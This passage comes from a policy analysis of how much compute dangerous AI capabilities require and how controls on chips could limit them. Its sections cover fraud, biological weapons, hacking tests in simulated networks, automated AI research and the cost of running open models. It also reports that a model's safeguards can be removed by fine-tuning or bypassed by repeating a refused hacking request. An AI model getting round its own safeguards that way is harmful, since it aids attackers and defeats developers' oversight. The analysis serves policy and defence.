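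One would expect this pattern from a smaller budget spent well. Reinforcement learning can improve mathematics and short programs with little compute, because a program can check the answers. Knowledge of rare facts and skill at long, messy tasks seem to depend more on the size of the model and the breadth of its training text. A regulator who relied on mathematics scores would therefore conclude that small clusters had caught up, even though tests of software repair would still show a clear gap. Which kind of test is the better guide to a particular danger depends on the abilities that danger requires.

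### What the figures mean for a hidden project

Commenting on backslashN's post, 2001zhaozhao concluded from Anthropic's disclosure that frontier models take less compute than people thought and that better algorithms are easier to find. Covert projects would therefore be easier than Plan A assumed, and a pause in AI development couldn't last as long.

For now, secrecy limits the first effect. DeepSeek published its methods and its model, but Anthropic has released neither, so a hidden project can't simply repeat an Opus run. Plan A would remove that protection by making new methods public. A run using the full 10^26 FLOP would still need more chips than a project could easily hide, but Anthropic said many of its models took considerably less compute. If one of the models that advanced the frontier took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 2,500 H100s could repeat the run in under eight months.

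## The compute behind dangerous capabilities seen so far

DeepSeek-V3 and the models that followed it nearly caught up with frontier models on some tests but stayed well behind on others. Whether a small cluster can train a dangerous model therefore depends on which capability makes it dangerous.

If a model has a dangerous ability, its training compute was enough to produce that ability, but less might also have been enough. Compute figures from existing models are therefore upper limits on the requirement. For the most serious dangers, these figures are often outsiders' guesses.

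### Fraud and disinformation

Fraud and disinformation take the least compute and are also the furthest from a catastrophe. In *Small models, big threats*, Prateek Puri of the research organisation RAND studied models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which people can run on their own computers.

Puri collected the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six standard tests and worked out how big a model had to be to average a given score. The size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. Size isn't the same as training compute, though, and Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to the tests. The best model on the list averaged only 52%.

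Puri then estimated the compute needed to run four campaigns based on real cases: a network of fake accounts that posted about 65,000 messages in two weeks about the Brexit referendum, email fraud against a company with 1,000 employees, phone scams that use cloned voices, and an app that makes fake nude images. Puri measured how much computation a V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, does to produce each piece of text, sound or image, and scaled this up to the whole campaign. Puri calculated a range for each campaign from many combinations of the uncertain inputs, then widened it tenfold at both ends. For every campaign, one V100 or one high-end Apple desktop chip could provide enough compute for a large part of the range. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, could provide more than the highest estimate for any campaign.

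A rough calculation supports this. Running a language model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so with Puri's inputs, generating the Brexit posts would take between 10^16 and 6 × 10^17 FLOP. One H100 at 40% utilisation could do the larger amount of computation in 25 minutes.

Puri also says that five ordinary business and academic workloads each take more compute than any of the campaigns, which seems too strong. By the same rule, the email fraud takes between 10^15 and 8 × 10^17 FLOP, while Puri's own figures are 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP for a day of call-centre transcription and 10^14 to 10^15 for a day of spam filtering. But predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP, and training a recommendation engine takes 10^18 to 10^19, so the objection to very low compute limits still holds for heavier workloads.

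All these figures are for running models. Training them took more compute, but still little by current standards. Microsoft's Phi-2, one of the two language models Puri measured, has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Puri cites an experiment in which models with 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. Training a model of that size on two trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10^22 FLOP.

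Some of the harm has already happened. The image app, released in 2019, used a lightweight model, and people downloaded it more than 95,000 times in its first week. Language models have probably contributed to fraud too, but investigators rarely disclose which ones the criminals used. Puri also concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small can run the campaigns successfully. Even so, this kind of harm almost certainly requires less than 10^24 FLOP.

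### Help with biological weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, because it couldn't rule out that the model would seriously help people with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. In one of its tests, people who used Opus 4 wrote plans that scored about 2.5 times as high as those of people who had only the internet. Two months later OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

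Neither company disclosed the training compute. Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 models is 7 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and gave at most a mild advantage in OpenAI's early 2024 trial.

gpt-oss-120b provides better evidence because outsiders know roughly how much compute it took. Before releasing it in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology, to find out what a malicious user could achieve. This version did worse than o3 and didn't reach the level at which OpenAI requires the safeguards it gave ChatGPT agent. By OpenAI's own tests, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP wasn't enough to reach that level in mid-2025.

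Two trials published in February 2026 got very different results on how much the AI models of 2025 help novices with biology. Researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio had novices answer difficult biology questions on a computer. Those with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The nonprofit Active Site had 153 novices spend eight weeks in a laboratory on harmless tasks that require similar skills to working with viruses. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those with only the internet.

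The laboratory trial is much closer to the real danger, because making a weapon takes practical skill as well as knowledge. But only about nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. Neither trial provides much evidence about the stronger models of late 2026.

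If Opus 4 was dangerous and took 7 × 10^25 FLOP to train, matching it in December 2026 would take about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming the compute required has fallen 3x a year, or 2 × 10^24 if it has fallen 10x a year. This is weak evidence, because the compute figure for Opus 4 is a guess and treating the model as dangerous was a precaution.

There is even less public evidence about other weapons. An article in Time points out that some AI companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic, but don't say whether the same models could help with chemical or explosive attacks.

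### Specialised biological models

Some models learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text. ESM3, which the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, learned from billions of proteins. It has 98 billion parameters and took about 10^24 FLOP to train. Evo 2, released by the Arc Institute in 2025, learned from DNA. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters:

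6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) = 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

These figures are much firmer than those for Claude or ChatGPT, because the developers published them or the numbers behind them.

Models like these can do things that chatbots can't. ESM3 designed a working fluorescent protein very different from any known natural one. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford designed complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, using smaller versions of Evo trained with around 10^23 FLOP or less. Sixteen of about 300 designs worked.

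The 2023 US executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for biological models. Its general threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have missed all of them, because they need far less compute to become useful when they don't have to learn language, history or programming. Even 10^23 FLOP was too high to cover AlphaFold 2.

A low threshold catches more models but does little to identify which of them are dangerous. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data, so the model did poorly on those viruses. Another developer could use the same 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train on different data and get a more dangerous model. Tools like Evo 2 mostly help people who already know what to design and have a laboratory to test it in, so they don't give a novice the kind of help that worried Anthropic.

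Nobody has publicly shown that a biological model makes an attack substantially easier, so the evidence doesn't establish how much compute a dangerous one would need. If such a model does turn out to be dangerous, training it could well take 10^24 FLOP or less.

### Hacking in controlled tests

In 2026, frontier models improved faster at hacking than at almost any other publicly tested skill. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and has models attack them. One of these, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

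Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish a multi-step cyber test, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Two years earlier, the best models could barely do beginners' exercises.

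Mythos Preview at first failed to solve Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. According to The Decoder, a newer version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws in software from working out how to exploit them. On an index of about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). The evidence of a leap in finding flaws was weaker. In May, 21 large organisations reported 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but they were also spending far more to find them. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, which is heavily checked software.

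The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the software flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If so, part of this ability takes much less compute than Mythos Preview did. But recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, and a hacker still has to exploit it.

In December the AI Security Institute reported results from a harder network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

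In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. The paper lists several reasons for caution: no security team was watching, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the public version's safeguards. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of compute, enough to rent one H100 for 17 hours at $3 an hour. Limits on the compute used to run models would therefore hardly hinder an attacker who already had a model this strong.

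None of these models has a published figure for training compute. Nesov thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably took less than 10^26 FLOP to train and the Mythos models took more. On the security company Irregular's benchmark of complete attacks, Opus 4.8 succeeded 17% of the time, Mythos Preview 29% and Mythos 5 37%. If Nesov is right, the models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP carry out attacks more reliably, but those trained with less can still complete some.

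The requirement has also fallen quickly. By October 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could hack as well as the best closed models from about the time of Mythos Preview. That comparison rests on an index score, which doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 could finish The Last Ones. GLM-5.3 may also have taken more compute than its predecessor, which took 7 × 10^24 FLOP. But with late-2026 methods, a model that can attack a weakly defended network probably takes about 10^25 FLOP, even if the first one took over 10^26. A model that can complete Zero Energy probably still takes around 10^26 or more, since one of OpenAI's recent models failed every time.

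### Attacks with cheap open models

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers who combine freely available hacking software with cheap open models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. One of these hacking programs was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

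The NCSC wrote that attackers were exploiting no "new or novel" weaknesses, and that their software gave a typical attacker no new capability. AI made attackers faster, cheaper and more thorough, but ordinary security measures would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect because the software makes a lot of noise on a network, though future versions may be stealthier. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC also expects AI to change the speed and scale of attacks more than the attackers' goals.

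The NCSC's tone changed a week later, after the Zero Energy results. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, it told all organisations to reconsider their risks. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency advised them to expose less of their systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. The NCSC's earlier and later statements are compatible, because the earlier one describes attacks on real organisations and the later one responds to a test of models that the public can use only with safeguards.

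The strongest open models of 2025 and early 2026 took between 3 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If attackers used models like these, under 10^25 FLOP is enough to automate familiar attacks. But the NCSC hasn't said which models they used, and attackers who bought access from resellers may have used much larger ones.

A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors an "unwinnable battle." That is probably right for models that automate known attacks, since anyone can already download them. It is less clear for models that can break into a network like Zero Energy, because nobody had released the weights of such a model by early December.

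### Automated AI research

Automating AI research could weaken chip controls more than any other ability. Automated researchers would find better methods sooner, which would lower the compute needed for every other dangerous capability. A requirement that falls 10x a year would fall that much in less than five months if methods improved 2.5 times as fast. Automated researchers might also discover the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects, which would make his estimate of 2 × 10^22 FLOP relevant much sooner.

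By late 2026, models could do a lot of this research, but far from all of it. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities and judged the results.

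OpenAI published figures on its AI agents' performance in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed 75% of difficult programming tasks involving software that runs models.

METR found a similar weakness in judgement. Its staff asked models to design new tests for AI and found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such judgements, because nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice.

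Benchmarks may therefore make models look better at research than they are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts extrapolated from METR's task lengths with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. The internal tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, but they are the work that AI has to automate.

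Even with these weaknesses, the models seem to speed up research a lot. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of that pace caused by AI as a threshold, and Cotra reports that the company told investors it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra thinks, based on METR's findings, that it already has. Anthropic's staff say informally that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's estimate of 10. But people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

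This process might keep accelerating even without more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better models do more research, which produces better models. He thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the most pessimistic views, under which a shortage of compute for experiments would have prevented it. But a shortage could still slow the loop later, and progress might also slow if the best new methods appear only in ever larger training runs. If neither happens, freezing the number of chips wouldn't stop the compute requirement from falling faster and faster.

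Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much compute the internal models took. The company's strongest models may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP, so speeding up AI research this much probably takes close to that much compute or more. No known model can fully automate the research, so doing that with current methods must take even more compute, though nobody knows how much more.

This ability would also be less useful on a small cluster, because automated research takes a lot of compute. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day, which would rent about 320 H100s for a day at $3 an hour each. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than the prices behind the $23,000 figure, but a hidden cluster of 250 H100s might still support only a few researchers using AI at that rate.

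### Where the evidence puts each requirement

The last column of the table is a judgement of how much compute each ability would need with the methods of late 2026. This can be less than the first model to show the ability used, because methods have improved since.

| Danger | Evidence | Compute of the models involved | Likely requirement in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and disinformation | Real harm, experiments and simulations | 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, calculated | Below 10^24 |
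| Helping novices make biological weapons | Developers couldn't rule it out; trials disagree | About 7 × 10^25 FLOP for Opus 4, a guess | Open; near or below 10^25 if Opus 4 was dangerous |
| Specialised biological design | Useful designs, no known harm | 10^24 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP, published or calculated | Open; possibly 10^24 or less |
| Automating familiar cyberattacks | Real attacks | 3 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^24 FLOP if attackers used leading open models | Probably below 10^25 |
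| Taking over a weakly defended network | Simulation | Above 10^26 FLOP for Mythos Preview, a guess | Near 10^25 |
| Taking over a better-defended network | Simulation without defenders | Undisclosed | Near or above 10^26 |
| Doubling the pace of AI progress | Anthropic's internal data | Undisclosed | Near or above 10^26 |
| Fully automating AI research | Not yet achieved | None | Above 10^26, by an unknown margin |

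## What it takes to copy, adapt or run an existing model

The requirements in the table above are for training a model from scratch. Getting a capability that another developer's model already has usually takes far less compute, and may not require any training.

Developers who follow others need less compute because they can copy proven methods and train their models on a stronger model's answers. They also benefit from improvements in methods and chips since the first model was built. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, as Pilz, Heim and Brown note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023).

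### Who reaches a capability first

Pilz and colleagues connect money to performance with two functions:

performance = f_a(f_h(money spent))

The inner function, f_h, gives the number of operations a developer can buy with a given amount of money, and f_a gives the performance the developer gets from that many operations. Cheaper chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a. As a result, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. This is called the access effect. The same money also buys a better model each year, so the largest investors keep reaching new levels first, which is called the performance effect.

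The paper describes how an imaginary Capability X spreads to three groups. Large investors train frontier models, secondary actors such as smaller companies spend a lot without trying to lead, and individuals and academic groups have little compute. Suppose training a model with X first takes 10^26 FLOP, which 25,000 H100s can perform in 116 days. If the requirement falls 10x a year, a company with 2,500 H100s can train such a model after one year, and a university group with 25 H100s after three. If it falls 3x a year, they wait about two years and six years.

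Heim and Pilz write in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that by the time the second group reaches X, the largest investors already have a more dangerous capability, Y. Hacking roughly followed this pattern in 2026. GLM-5.3 had about caught up with Mythos Preview by October, but by December OpenAI's best models could take over a better-defended network.

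The basic model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone gets the same improvements, and that people use only models they trained themselves. The first two assumptions make followers look stronger than they are, because leading companies have raised their spending faster and keep their best methods secret. The third makes followers look much weaker, because anyone can download an open-weight model.

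### The time defenders get

Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious people the "critical period". The leading developer can use this time to find and fix software flaws before attackers have a model that can find them. Governments can use it to restrict other things an attacker needs, for instance by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

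The developer can give a warning only if it notices the capability, which it may not do without thorough testing. Theft or release of the weights ends the warning period immediately. A specialised biological model may need so little compute that a small group builds it first, with no large investor to give a warning.

In some fields, even a long warning might not help much. A very good protein model may not lead to a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. A leader's advantage also shrinks if followers can reach the best possible performance on a task, though the leader can still run more copies. If a model is too hard to control, its developer can't safely use it for defence, while falling costs let more people build similar models.

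Defenders may also be too slow. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a dispute about this. Clem Delangue runs Hugging Face, which hosts open models and used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. He argues that such systems can stop millions of other attacks. Papadatos, who opposes releasing dangerous models, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

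Fixing a flaw can even help attackers. The Firefox browser's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, so anyone can study the fix to find the flaw. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, enough to rent one H100 for two weeks.

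### Four routes to a capable model

The table gives an example of each route for a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, and running the model takes about 2. The costs assume that an H100 rents for $3 an hour and reaches 40% of its peak speed in training and 12% in generating text.

| Route | Example | FLOP | H100-hours | Cost |
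|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 28.5 trillion tokens | 6.8 × 10^24 | 4.7 million | $14 million |
| Distillation | 10 billion tokens written by a model of the same size | 3.2 × 10^21 | 3,500 | $11,000 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10^20 | 170 | $500 |
| Running | One hacking attempt of 100 million tokens | 8 × 10^18 | 18.5 | $56 |

The GLM-5 figures in the first row come from its model card, *GLM-5-FP8*. Developers who use published methods can get close to the frontier with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scores 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, released five months earlier, scores 150 and took perhaps 11 times as much compute, though that figure is speculative.

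The strongest open models have since grown. *Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot AI's 2026 model has 104 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on as much text as was used for GLM-5, the training took about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take 2,500 H100s almost seven months.

In distillation, a stronger model writes answers and a developer trains another model to imitate them. In the table's example, writing the answers takes 8 × 10^20 FLOP and training an existing open model on them takes 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Stanford's s1 took far less, about 10^19 FLOP of extra training. A company that sells access to a closed model can ban customers who collect its answers in bulk, but it can't take back answers they already have.

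Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards or teach it something new. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that removing safeguards is often easy for anyone who has the weights. The institute's testers didn't need to fine-tune DeepSeek V4-Pro, which refused some hacking tasks at first but did them after a few more requests.

Teaching a model new skills can take much more compute. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same pretrained model as GLM-5.2 and got all the improvement from further post-training, according to Spheron, a company that rents out chips. GLM-5.3 scored 28.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of command-line work, up from 4.6 for GLM-5.2. The reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 took at most 2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is up to about 60 times as much compute as the distillation example, but still much less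 than pretraining.

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro harder to misuse for hacking by cutting hacking data before it released the model's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Someone with suitable data could try to restore its hacking skills by fine-tuning. The compute needed would depend on how much the model had failed to learn.

Memory can be a bigger obstacle to fine-tuning than arithmetic. The usual method stores about 16 bytes for every parameter during training, including parameters that a given token doesn't use. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters, so it would need about 12 terabytes of memory, which is as much as 150 H100s hold. Developers can avoid most of this memory use by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of added ones.

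### Running GLM-5.3 on a small cluster

GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion parameters for each token, so generating one takes:

2 × (40 × 10^9) = 8 × 10^10 FLOP

At 12% of peak speed, a server with eight H100s performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, enough for 12,000 tokens a second if it works on many requests at once.

The model also has to fit into the server's 640 gigabytes of memory, but with 8-bit numbers it takes 704 gigabytes. *GLM-5.3-W4A8* describes a version that stores most of the parameters as 4-bit numbers and takes 372 gigabytes, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

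The rest of the memory limits how many tasks the server can work on at once, because the model stores a set of numbers for every token in its context. On a server of eight H20s, an Nvidia chip with more memory than the H100, the 4-bit version has room for 1.26 million tokens, which works out to about half a megabyte per token. Eight H100s have about 200 gigabytes left after a 10% reserve, enough for 400,000 tokens. They could run four agents with 100,000 tokens of context each, roughly the length of a novel, or forty agents with 10,000 each.

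A cluster of 250 H100s could therefore run around 125 agents on long tasks. Engineers could run more by spreading each copy of the model over several servers, so that the cluster stores fewer copies of the parameters. Kimi K3 needs more hardware. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes as 4-bit numbers, which would fill most of the memory in three H100 servers.

Open models are also cheap to run in practice. The AI Security Institute estimated that one 100-million-token attempt at its simulated company networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The GLM-5.2 figure is close to the $56 in the table.

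### How soon open models and gaming cards catch up

Once an open-weight model has a dangerous capability, anyone with a server can use it, and defenders lose their head start. On Epoch AI's index, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months in October 2025 and four months, or 8 points, in May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the delay at 4.4 months, based on METR's data on task length.

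*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, measuring each open model's lag from the date a public closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would give defenders more time, but only if the companies told them.

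Open models are further behind at hacking. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute put their lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released through most of 2025. On short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, but on long simulated attacks it matched only the older Opus 4.5. In October, Epoch AI measured a lag of six to seven months.

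A few months can mean a large difference in ability when progress is this fast. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Public tests may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

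| Comparison with the best closed models | Date of estimate | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, general ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at release, general ability (Raschka) | November 2026 | 2 months |
| Open models, hacking (AI Security Institute) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open models, hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Models that fit on one gaming card (Epoch AI) | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |

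The last row comes from an Epoch AI study of models small enough to run on one RTX 5090, a gaming card that then cost under $2,500. Epoch AI warned that the real delay might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

Epoch AI's later scores suggest that the delay was near the top of that range in early 2026. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February, has 35 billion parameters, which take up about 18 of the card's 32 gigabytes when stored as 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI gives Alibaba's hosted version a score of 144.9. The frontier had reached 144.6 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025, 11 months earlier. The comparison is rough, because the 90% interval for Qwen's score runs from 141 to 151 and the 4-bit version may be slightly worse than the hosted one.

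If the 11-month delay holds, a gaming card will be able to run a model with Mythos Preview's general ability by about March 2027. Matching its hacking ability would probably take longer. Even so, home users would be able to run an open-weight model years before they could afford to train an equivalent one.

### When the number of chips still matters

Running a model takes chips too, so controlling chips can still limit some dangers after the weights have spread. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) considers what happens if AI improves mainly by using more computation on each answer. If a model needs 100 times more computation per task, the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks. Stealing its weights then saves the thief relatively little, because running it is the main expense.

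Automating AI research is the clearest case where this helps, since it would take many copies working for a long time. By the estimate above, 1,000 agents on long tasks need 250 servers, or 2,000 H100s, about as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. A hacking campaign needs less compute. Ten thousand attempts like the one in the table would take 185,000 H100-hours, or at least a month on 250 H100s. Limits on chips could slow such a campaign but probably wouldn't stop it.

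Long reasoning would not stop someone who needs only one success. If the hacking attempt took 100 times as much computation, it would cost $5,600 and use 250 H100s for about seven hours. A million tokens of advice on making a weapon would take 8 × 10^16 FLOP, a hundredth of what the original attempt took.

Ord argues that long reasoning could make this kind of misuse easier, because a weaker model might be good enough if someone uses enough compute on a few important questions. He cites an estimate that ten times more inference compute can improve a model as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining. In one of his examples, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 when it gets 10,000 times more inference compute. If that worked for a dangerous task, 250 H100s could train a sufficient model in four months. But performance often stops improving after inference compute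 grows by a few orders of magnitude, and raising that limit takes a lot of research.

Ord also expects inference to be harder to monitor than training. Training works best with all the chips in one place, while a developer can spread inference over many smaller sites and companies. Export controls and checks on cloud customers would then do less to stop a capability from spreading.

Ord became more cautious about how much protection the cost of inference gives. In the first version of his analysis, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he expected rapid growth in inference to make open-weight models, and the security of closed ones, less important. In the October version he wrote "somewhat" less important, which fits the low running costs of 2026 better. Caparelli Piochi's response, *The Inference Gap*, takes up Ord's concern about rules that focus on training and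 proposes reforms to cover inference.

This protection also weakens over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year for frontier models. At that rate, a task that costs 100 times what an attacker can afford becomes affordable in two to three years. The computation required falls more slowly than the price, because part of the price drop comes from better chips and competition between sellers.

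Distillation can shorten the wait by training a model to answer in one step questions that used to take it long reasoning. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, by repeatedly searching through possible moves and training its network to predict the results of the search. Without search, the finished network still played at professional level, rated 3,055, compared with 5,185 with search. Ord noted in 2025 that no company had shown the same process working for language models. If a company does so and releases the weights, others could use the improved model without repeating the reasoning that produced it.

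## How much compute lies outside any control

How much compute counts as uncontrolled depends on who is trying to control it. US export rules give American inspectors no access to chips already in China, but a treaty signed by China could cover most of them. Either way, the authorities would lose track of some chips, and others would be in clusters too small to fall under reporting requirements.

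### Who owns the world's chips

Governments could easily name the owners of most AI chips. Epoch AI found that five big technology companies, led by Google, increased their share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the other 29% is nearly 6 million. Chinese companies, smaller cloud companies and AI developers own much of that remainder, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists a significant minority of the world's compute under "Other".

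The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Together with xAI, they used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI estimates that the total is probably still under half with the laboratories inside Google and Meta included. An agreement that monitored only the leading developers would therefore miss most of the world's AI chips.

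The share of compute in large data centres is less certain. Epoch AI's public map of these sites covers only a minority of the world's compute, but the map is incomplete, so the true share is probably higher.

Even 1% of 20 million H100-equivalents is 200,000, enough for eighty clusters of 2,500. The same percentage amounts to more hardware as the industry grows, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024.

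### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly as much as xAI had at the time.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first method adds up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, of which two cases account for 252,000. Epoch then guessed that between 10% and 80% of such diversion becomes public, which gives a median estimate of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the chips each one sells in a year, and gives a median of 700,000. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because they use some of the same reports.

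Some orders in this trade are large enough for a small cluster. One seller told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

Smuggled chips are only part of the compute that the United States can't control. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents in total, with a 90% interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. This includes chips that Chinese companies rent through the cloud. The US government could cut off access to some of the rented chips, but it can't disconnect chips inside China.

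### Gaming cards and training over the internet

These totals cover AI chips and exclude gaming cards. Nobody seems to have counted gaming cards as carefully, but people certainly own many millions of them. An RTX 4090 is about a sixth as fast as an H100, so 150,000 RTX 4090s could in principle perform 10^26 FLOP in 116 days at 40% utilisation.

The main obstacle is communication, because machines that train a model together have to keep exchanging their changes to its parameters. For a model with 72 billion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange is 144 gigabytes, which takes 19 minutes over a gigabit internet line. Ordinary training requires an exchange after every step. A method called DiLoCo lets each site train alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges, though the copies of the model drift slightly apart.

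Memory is another obstacle for home computers. At 16 bytes per parameter, a card with 24 gigabytes can train a model of at most 1.5 billion parameters. Owners could split a bigger model across many cards, but the cards would then have to communicate much more.

In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, Ege Erdil says that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers is almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Training one across several small data centres is more plausible, according to the article.

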